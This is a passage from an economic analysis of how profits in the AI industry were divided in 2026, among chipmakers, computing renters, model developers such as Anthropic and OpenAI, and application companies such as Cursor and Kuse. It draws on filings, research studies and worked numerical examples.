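Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor. Its contract let it cancel after a change of ownership, and it proposed to cut off access on 12 November and withhold new models until then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes the decision to past breaches of contract by Musk's companies. Anthropic had earlier cut off Windsurf, another coding start-up, while Windsurf was in talks to sell itself. Suppliers control access as well as price, and a sale that solves one supply problem can create another. Cursor had let programmers choose among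 competing developers' models, which is harder to offer when one of those developers owns it.

Cursor no longer publishes its own accounts. Its revenue is included in that of SpaceX's AI division, which was $7.56 billion in the quarter to September (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). That total also includes other businesses, including computing that SpaceX leases to Anthropic, so it doesn't show how much Cursor earns or whether it makes a profit.

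Cursor's founders and investors captured a great deal of value, if their SpaceX shares hold their price, by selling the company for more than its own profits could have justified. Before the deal, Cursor forecast annualised revenue of more than $6 billion by the end of 2026. If it kept 20% of $6 billion as profit each year, SpaceX would need 50 years to earn back what it paid, so SpaceX must expect much more growth or benefits elsewhere. Musk has said that training on Cursor's data significantly improved Grok, xAI's model. A popular application may be worth far more to a model developer that lacks customers than it could earn on its own.

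### Kuse and Palantir

Kuse, a much smaller company, had no such buyer. It makes a workspace where people use AI on their documents. In August 2025 it announced annualised revenue of $9 million, 60 days after launch and without outside investment. By early 2026 more than 10,000 people were signing up every day, and its founder, Wu Xiankun, was trying to slow the growth.

Each new user received trial credits worth several dollars. If the average was $3, 10,000 new users would have cost $30,000 a day, or about $11 million a year, slightly more than the company's annualised revenue. After changing its prices many times, Kuse reached a gross margin just above zero. Wu told 祝 that application companies were really reselling tokens and counting the whole sale as their own revenue. He had seen gross margins as low as −200% among similar products. He decided not to raise money because most of it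 would go to his suppliers as the company grew.

He also regrets how he chose the product. Kuse began as a large canvas on which users could arrange files, partly because the model developers were all building chatbots and seemed unlikely to copy it. But a product can be safe from competitors because there is no market for it. The team spent a long time improving how people read PDFs on the canvas, then concluded that hardly anyone wanted to.

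A software company can pay for models and keep its margins. Palantir sells software that brings an organisation's records together and helps its staff act on them. According to its annual reports, its gross margin was 79% in 2022. In 2023 it launched a product that connects other developers' language models to those records, and its margin in 2024 was 80%.

Palantir's customers pay mainly for the software and the work of fitting it to their organisation. If a customer pays $1 million a year and uses $50,000 worth of tokens, doubling token prices lowers the gross margin on that contract by only five percentage points. But Palantir's margins on AI work may be thinner than its company-wide gross margin. Palantir was already 20 years old and had large government contracts when it added language models, so its success is more encouraging for established software companies than for start-ups.

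### When Amazon and Google competed with their own sellers

Other companies faced this danger before AI. Microsoft's treatment of Netscape is the famous case, but one case cannot show how often a platform's owner competes with the businesses that rely on it, or which of them it chooses to compete with.

Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, tracked more than 160,000 products that independent sellers offered on Amazon, and found that after ten months Amazon had started selling about 3% of them itself. At a steady rate, that would come to about 17% in five years. Amazon was more likely to choose popular products with high ratings, so the most successful sellers ran the greatest risk. It was less likely to choose products that needed more effort from the seller.

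Zhu and Liu also compared the products Amazon began selling itself with similar ones it did not. Shipping costs fell and demand rose, so customers benefited. Small sellers who had lost a product to Amazon seemed less willing to expand on the site.

The comparison with AI has limits. Amazon could stock exactly the same toaster as an independent seller, but a model developer has to build its own version of an application, which may be worse. However, coding agents are making such copies much quicker to build.

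Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, studied Android developers who had reason to expect competition from Google, which owns Android. They compared how those developers and others changed their behaviour over time. The threatened developers put less work into the affected apps and raised their prices, which makes sense if they wanted to earn what they could before Google took their customers. They shifted their effort to new apps and to existing ones that Google did not threaten. Many of the affected apps had similar functions, so Wen and Zhu think some of the abandoned work would have been wasteful duplication.

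Fear of being copied can discourage investment before any copying takes place. Application companies already receive only part of the benefit of their research, which is the problem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described, and this fear makes it worse. Model developers have some reason to avoid competing with applications, since applications bring them customers, but a promise not to compete is hard to believe after Anthropic released Claude Code, which competes with coding applications built on its models.

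### Stores, apps and plugins

Model developers have also tried to turn their own products into platforms. In January 2024 OpenAI opened the GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT. Users had already made more than three million of them. The store never became anything like Apple's App Store, and its design helps explain why. A customised version consists mostly of written instructions and perhaps a few files, so anyone can imitate a popular one. Makers also could not set a price, whereas iPhone developers can. OpenAI promised to pay American makers according to use, which gave them little reason to spend a long time improving something a rival could quickly copy.

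In October 2025 OpenAI began letting companies offer apps inside ChatGPT conversations. The first included Spotify, Zillow and Booking.com, which bring music licences, property listings and hotel rooms that ChatGPT doesn't have. Such companies are much harder to copy than a set of instructions, but they may have to pay for access to customers. Suppose a travel site earns $30 from a booking and currently pays a search engine $10 for the customer. If most travellers started planning in ChatGPT and rarely looked elsewhere, OpenAI could charge the site almost $30 for the same customer.

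In January 2026, Anthropic added plugins to Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks. A plugin combines instructions for a particular job, such as reviewing contracts, with connections to the software needed for it. Anthropic published the first plugins openly, so customers and competitors can easily copy them.

Plugins like these don't tie customers to Claude very tightly, but they can still harm a start-up. 祝 describes a founder who raised more than $1 million in December 2025 for a product that turned written requests into automated workflows. A month later, "skills", instructions that an agent loads for a particular task, were spreading quickly. The product went on to earn hundreds of thousands of dollars in its best month, and 70–80% of its customers renewed. The founder still couldn't raise more money, because investors believed that skills would replace his product.

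The Model Context Protocol limits one kind of lock-in by letting a company change its AI assistant without rebuilding every connection to its business programs. Connecting five assistants to 20 programs would take 100 separate connectors without a common standard, but only 25 implementations if each assistant and each program supports the standard once.

A company that switched assistants would still have to replace what the old one had learned about it, as well as the instructions and tests its staff had written. The protocol also doesn't oblige anyone to share data. In 2025 Slack's owner, Salesforce, changed its terms to stop other software companies from copying and indexing customers' messages in bulk, which hurt companies that sold AI search across all of a customer's programs. An open standard lets a company choose its assistant more freely, but the assistant is of limited use if the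 firm that stores the company's records blocks access to them.

### The fall in software shares

Claude's plugins had their most visible effect on the stock market. One of the first plugins was for legal work. On 3 February 2026, a few days after Anthropic released it, Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information and software, lost more than 15% of its market value. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents to small businesses, lost almost 20%. Shares in companies with no connection to law also fell. Traders called the fall the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which is software that customers rent over the internet.

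The plugin was modest and could not have cost these companies much revenue in a few days. Investors were more likely reacting to the prospect that model developers would sell finished work directly to law firms and other customers. Many also feared that agents would reduce the number of employees who needed a software licence.

A small change in expectations can have a large effect on a share price. If a company pays out all its profit and that profit grows at a constant rate, the price of a share is roughly

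annual profit per share / (required return − growth rate).

Suppose a software company earns $10 a share, investors require a return of 9% a year, and they expect profits to grow by 4% a year forever. The share is worth 10 / 0.05, or $200. If they now expect growth of 2%, it is worth 10 / 0.07, or about $143. The price has fallen by 29% without the company losing any customers.

By September, Rike and Buchanan were describing Salesforce, ServiceNow, Workday and SAP as prosperous companies "becoming AI giants". They credit stored data, customers' trust, large customer bases and plenty of money, but cite none of the companies' results to support the claim. The growth in Microsoft's paid Copilot seats during 2026 is firmer evidence that an established company can sell AI.

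Results like these show that customers didn't abandon established software in 2026. They don't show whether investors were wrong about the following ten years, because many large customers sign multiyear contracts and would need even longer to move their records. Two quarters of good sales rule out only the fastest collapse, though a sharp fall in renewals would have confirmed the investors' fears.

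### What protects an application

Storing customers' records is probably an application company's best protection. A firm that runs its sales through Salesforce has years of records there, and any AI that works on its sales needs access to them. An application that only reads records stored elsewhere is much easier to replace. Cursor's customers, for example, generally keep their code where Claude Code can read it just as well. Even a company that stores the records is not fully protected, because a large customer can insist on the right to export its data, and AI agents may do much of the tedious work of moving it.

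A company that accepts liability for its results is protected from rivals that make more mistakes. Suppose a service charges $100 to handle an insurance claim, pays $5 for the model, and makes a mistake in one claim out of 100, with each mistake costing it $5,000. Mistakes then cost an average of $50 per claim, ten times as much as the model. If years of testing let the service halve its error rate, it would save $25 per claim, while a rival with a free model would save only $5. Liability could also ruin a careless company, because an error rate of 2% would cost it $100 per claim, its whole fee.

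Regulation can keep out of a market any model developer that doesn't want to become a law firm or a bank. ChatGPT could help people draft the same letters as Garfield, the debt-recovery firm, but OpenAI would need the regulator's approval to act as their solicitor. Other law firms can already act as solicitors, so regulation protects Garfield less from them than from its suppliers. Those firms could buy the same models and offer to chase the same debts for less.

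Distribution, the ability to reach customers cheaply, is a big advantage, but start-ups rarely have it. Microsoft and OpenAI can each offer a new product to hundreds of millions of existing users. Cursor was an exception among start-ups, with more than a million daily users by April 2026. That audience helps explain why SpaceX wanted to buy Cursor, but Cursor's customers still tried Claude Code.

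A start-up usually begins without any of these assets and has to acquire them before a larger company copies its product. Kuse connected its AI to Slack in January 2026, five months before Anthropic launched Claude Tag. Wu thinks that lead was too short for people to form habits, or for Kuse to earn enough revenue to survive without those habits.

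## Who earned the profits in 2026

Outsiders know about the finances of Cursor and Kuse mostly from interviews and leaks, but the finances of their suppliers became much clearer in the autumn of 2026. On 26 October Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, and a week later it added its results for July to September. CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out, reported its results for the same quarter on 10 November. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* repeats The Information's first-quarter figures for OpenAI.

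| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–March | About $5.7 billion | About −$7.0 billion | −122% |
| Anthropic | January–March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −35% |
| Anthropic | April–June | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion | 8% |
| Anthropic | July–September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
| CoreWeave | July–September | $3.7 billion | $0.2 billion | 6% |

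CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million in the quarter but lost $709 million after $846 million of net interest and some smaller items. The company borrows heavily to buy chips, so its lenders gained more from the quarter than its shareholders did.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are hard to fit into such a table because they don't consistently separate their AI business from the rest. The technology writer Azeem Azhar, whose firm tries to reconstruct the missing figures, says in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript* that the big cloud companies used to earn gross margins of 50–60% and are giving up some of that margin to establish themselves in AI.

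Chipmakers were already earning far more than the model developers. TSMC's $53 billion profit in 2025 was more than Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Memory makers have been gaining too. According to Azhar's research, memory accounts for 18% of the cost of a data centre, up from 2% in 2021, and he says its three main suppliers are sold out a year in advance. But he warns that memory makers tend to lose years of gains when a boom ends.

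Chip makers look especially profitable during a boom because they are paid first. If a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips that will last five years, the chip maker records $10 billion of revenue immediately, while the cloud company records a cost of $2 billion a year. In the first year, the two companies' accounts together leave out $8 billion of cost that somebody will have to earn back from customers later.

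### Anthropic's $80 billion loss

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, but it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of that loss to changes in the value of financial instruments, chiefly convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Most of the loss therefore did not come from selling AI.

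Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that can be converted into 1% of its shares, when the whole company is worth $100 billion. If the company's value rises to $400 billion, the note is worth $4 billion. The company must then record a $3 billion loss, even though it will settle the debt with shares rather than cash. In the same way, Anthropic's loss was enormous because the company had become so much more valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the notes have in effect already been converted. The other shareholders do bear a cost, because the noteholder gets $4 billion of shares for $1 billion and they own less of the company. But this cost doesn't show whether customers pay more for Claude than it costs to provide.

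Anthropic's operating loss, which excludes these financing items, was $693 million for the half-year. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports a third figure, an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue. This figure excludes $2.3 billion in employee stock pay and charitable contributions, which Anthropic did not pay in cash.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an adjusted profit of $2.46 billion and an ordinary loss of $567 million. The $3 billion difference includes share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Leaving out the donations makes sense if the aim is to judge the business. Leaving out the share-based pay is harder to defend, because Anthropic's engineers would presumably want more cash if they got no shares. Counting the share-based pay as a cost but not the donations gives a profit of about $1.4 billion,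 or 8% of revenue. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, which was right only if the donations are left out.

Anthropic also collected more cash than it spent. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings because it rents nearly all its computing.

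### Computing costs and revenue

Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. The table combines the totals in Sacra's *Anthropic* with the first-half figure of $8.945 billion from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
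| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue | About 71 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |

The second quarter went better than Anthropic had expected. In May, Quartz (2026) reported a forecast that computing would cost 56 cents for each dollar of revenue. The trend reversed in the third quarter, when revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter and computing costs rose by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

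The amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), attributes the loss mainly to the donation charge and to $5 billion of computing rented on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. If Anthropic had rented the same machines for half the price, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion. So the shortage that SemiAnalysis expected to protect developers' margins was also raising their costs, and the extra money went to the companies that rent out computing.

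Price competition had a smaller effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. If customers had used Claude just as much at the old prices, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher.

### Commitments that Anthropic cannot cancel

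Anthropic is trying to avoid short-term prices by reserving computing years ahead. In the October prospectus, Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion. The November amendment gave a broader total of $895.4 billion for all purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $214 billion of this covers arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. The remaining $680 billion or so looks firm.

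Anthropic's computing payments run until 2045, and about half fall due before 2031. It owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. After that, the payments average about $105 billion a year through the end of 2030. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing. To keep that ratio while spending $105 billion a year, it would need annual revenue of around $220 billion, more than three times its third-quarter rate.

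Anthropic's customers have committed to much less, with signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's costs are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. About 79% of revenue comes from customers who pay by use, and the five largest customers account for a quarter of the total. Spellbook, for example, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to Sacra. So far, though, Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, which means that existing customers overall are spending roughly nine times as much as they did a year earlier.

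Some of the contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic pays even for computing it doesn't use. Suppose a developer expects $200 billion of revenue in a year, has committed to $100 billion of computing and has $70 billion of other costs, for a profit of $30 billion. If revenue is 20% lower, at $160 billion, the developer loses $10 billion. If it could also cut its computing by 20%, it would save $20 billion and make a profit of $10 billion.

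An AI developer, unlike a fibre carrier, can in principle stop buying when demand slows, but Anthropic has given up much of that freedom in exchange for lower prices and a guaranteed supply.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In November it priced its shares at $83 and sold about 956 million new ones, raising roughly $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together these sums would cover about three years of its commitments at the coming year's level, but the annual amount is due to rise.

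### Why published margins disagree

Figures for the profitability of Anthropic's models vary widely. Tunguz puts its gross margin at −94% in 2024 and 40–50% in 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated over 70% for inference in early 2026. PitchBook (2026) inferred about 44% for the second quarter of 2026, and the prospectus shows an operating margin of 8% for that quarter.

The figures differ partly because they cover different periods, and a figure for 2025 doesn't contradict a higher one for 2026. Figures for the same quarter also differ because they count different costs. The next table uses Anthropic's second-quarter results. The prospectus figures in these reports combine the computing costs of serving customers and training new models, so the first row assumes, purely for illustration, that 60% of those costs came from serving customers.

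| Costs counted | Left from each $100 of revenue |
|---|---|
| Computing to serve customers (assumed) | $71 |
| All computing, including training and research | $52 |
| All operating costs except share-based pay and donations | $19 |
| All operating costs | $8 |

On that assumption, a margin of over 70% on inference is compatible with an operating margin of 8%. PitchBook's 44% figure is exactly what remains after the 56 cents per dollar of revenue that Anthropic had forecast spending on computing, so PitchBook probably counts training as a cost of sales. Sacra cautions against calling what is left after all computing costs a gross margin, because those costs include training.

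Another way Tunguz gets a 2026 margin of 70–80% is from figures that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave in a podcast. Patel said that computing costs $10–15 million a year per megawatt and that Anthropic's revenue per megawatt had gone "as high as" $50 million. The calculation uses peak rather than average revenue and leaves out the megawatts that Anthropic uses for training. Tunguz says that training and staff costs account for the difference between this margin and the much smaller operating profit.

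The margin on inference is the right figure for deciding whether to sell one more token. Investors also need to count the cost of training, because a developer that stopped training would soon be selling an outdated model. But a fast-growing developer can report losses even when every model it makes is profitable. This would happen if each model earned back twice its training cost in the following year and each new one cost 2.4 times as much to train as the last, the growth rate that Garicano and Saa-Requejo use.

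| Year | Earned by last year's model | Spent training the next one | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1.0 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| 2 | $2.0 billion | $2.4 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| 3 | $4.8 billion | $5.8 billion | −$1.0 billion |

The company makes no annual profit in its first three years, even though each model earns twice what was spent on it. If the year-3 model earns its $11.5 billion and training costs stop growing, the company becomes very profitable. If that model flops, the company has lost more than it spent on the first two models combined. Its accounts for those three years look the same in both cases.

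### Tunguz's division of gross profit

Comparing layers by revenue can count the same money more than once. If a customer pays an application company $10, and that company pays Anthropic $6, and Anthropic pays Amazon $4, the three companies' revenues add up to $20, although the customer spent only $10. Azhar's estimates remove this duplication. He told Excess Returns that customers outside China spent about $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. He thinks that most of the value still went to infrastructure, and that model developers' share rose from 9% in early 2025 to 11% a year later.

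*Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (Tunguz, 2026) divides gross profit very differently, with 3% going to power, 5% to data centres, 28% to rented computing, 24% to inference and 40% to applications. Tunguz converted every layer's prices into dollars per watt of computing capacity per year. Electricity costs $0.80, and a data centre operator rents out space and power for $1.98. A company like CoreWeave charges $9 for computing, and a company that runs models charges $15 for inference. Tunguz then assumed that an application company has a gross margin of 40%, so it must charge $25 to cover $15 of inference and keep $10.

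Each layer's gross profit is its price minus the price of the layer below. Computing, for example, earns $9.00 − $1.98 = $7.02. For power, Tunguz had no separate costs to subtract, so the whole $0.80 counts as profit. If *P* is the price of the application, total gross profit is

(*P* − 15) + (15 − 9) + (9 − 1.98) + (1.98 − 0.80) + 0.80 = *P*.

The gross profits always add up to *P*, the price the customer pays, because the other terms cancel. The application company's share is (*P* − 15) / *P*, which is by definition its gross margin. Tunguz assumed a 40% gross margin for the application company, so his calculation gave it 40% of the gross profits. The table repeats the calculation with other margins and keeps the input cost at $15.

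| Layer | Share at 20% application margin | Share at 40% | Share at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Data centres | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| Rented computing | 37% | 28% | 19% |
| Inference | 32% | 24% | 16% |
| Applications | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Price to the customer | $18.75 | $25.00 | $37.50 |

Applications come third at a 20% margin, and would still come third at 25%, Bessemer's average for fast-growing AI companies, behind computing at 35% and inference at 30%. At Cursor's margin in the winter of 2025–26, their share would be negative. Tunguz states his assumption, but the 40% is not evidence that application companies are winning.

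The price of inference is also uncertain. Tunguz based the $15 per watt on a hypothetical model running on Nvidia's GB300 chips, but Patel's figure for Anthropic works out to as much as $50. At $50, with nothing else changed, inference would earn 49% of gross profit and rented computing only 8%, while applications would still earn 40%.

### Chips as a cost

Tunguz notes that his 28% figure for rented computing is "before GPU depreciation". Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over the years of its life, and it is the main cost for a company that buys chips. In the third quarter, CoreWeave's depreciation and amortization (the equivalent charge for assets such as patents) came to $1.89 billion, or 52% of its $3.66 billion in revenue.

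If the same proportion applies to the $9 in Tunguz's chain, it comes to about $4.65. The computing layer's profit then falls from $7.02 to $2.37, and its share of total profit from 28% to 12%. The applications share rises to 49% and the inference share to 29%, though their profits are unchanged.

Most of the $4.65 presumably went to Nvidia and other equipment makers, which are not among Tunguz's five layers. If they kept half of it as gross profit, they would earn about as much per watt as the companies that rent out their chips. His calculation of who captures the most margin in AI therefore omits the suppliers that, according to SemiAnalysis, were first to take the profits.

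The result also depends on how long chips last. Azhar considers six years reasonable. If the $4.65 annual cost assumes six years but the chips are obsolete after three, the true cost is $9.30 a year and the computing layer loses $2.28 per watt. A company can report profits for several years before finding out which assumption was right.

Some owners will have recovered their money by then. Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, under an agreement running to May 2029. Azhar estimates that SpaceX had spent about $26 billion on equipment to serve Anthropic and Google, so Anthropic's payments alone would match that in 21 months, before electricity and other running costs.

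### Why the split may change

At the end of 2026, new contracts were already shifting profit to companies that rent out computing. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November that the price of new computing on four- and five-year contracts was rising to $20–25 per watt. CoreWeave's existing contracts average about $9. If computing cost $20 and customers still paid $25 for the finished application, model and application companies would have $5 to share, compared with $16 in Tunguz's example. They would have to raise prices, find cheaper models or lose money. But when enough new data centres open, computing prices could fall and that $11 difference could go back to model and application companies.

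Investors are also paying for part of what customers use. By Augment's figures, OpenAI spent about $2.22 in the first quarter for every dollar it took in. Some of the extra spending went to research that may earn money later, and some let people use ChatGPT for less than it cost to provide. Either way, a large part of the money became revenue for OpenAI's suppliers. If investors provided less funding, those suppliers would lose sales even if customers wanted AI as much as before.

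Some of the investors are also suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* finds that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. Google owns part of Anthropic, which has promised to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it all on renting the cloud company's computers, the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, and perhaps a large profit, even though no outside customer has paid either company.

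Such deals can also produce profits without a sale. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Amazon's filing for the second quarter of 2026, in which Amazon wrote up the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion. That gain comes from the price investors paid for Anthropic, not from renting out computers, and a fall in Anthropic's value could reverse it.

A circular deal is a problem only if the developer cannot eventually pay its bills from its own sales. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion of cash after computing costs in the first nine months of 2026, so its customers were covering its bills, regardless of earlier investment. OpenAI's suppliers had no such assurance in the first quarter.

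The market is still young, and the shares of profit could change a great deal. Azhar cites data from Ramp, a payments company, in which the median American business was spending $11 per employee per month on AI. Ramp's customers are more technical than average. He sees profit moving from hardware towards applications, as it did with earlier technologies, but says nobody knows whether AI will follow the same path.

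Company accounts don't include what users gain from AI. The latest survey estimate put that gain at $183 billion a year for American consumers alone, more than twice Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. Anthropic's filing records the $600 million in price cuts and discounts that quarter as a reduction in sales, but this was also a gain for its customers, who could keep the money or pass it on to their own customers.
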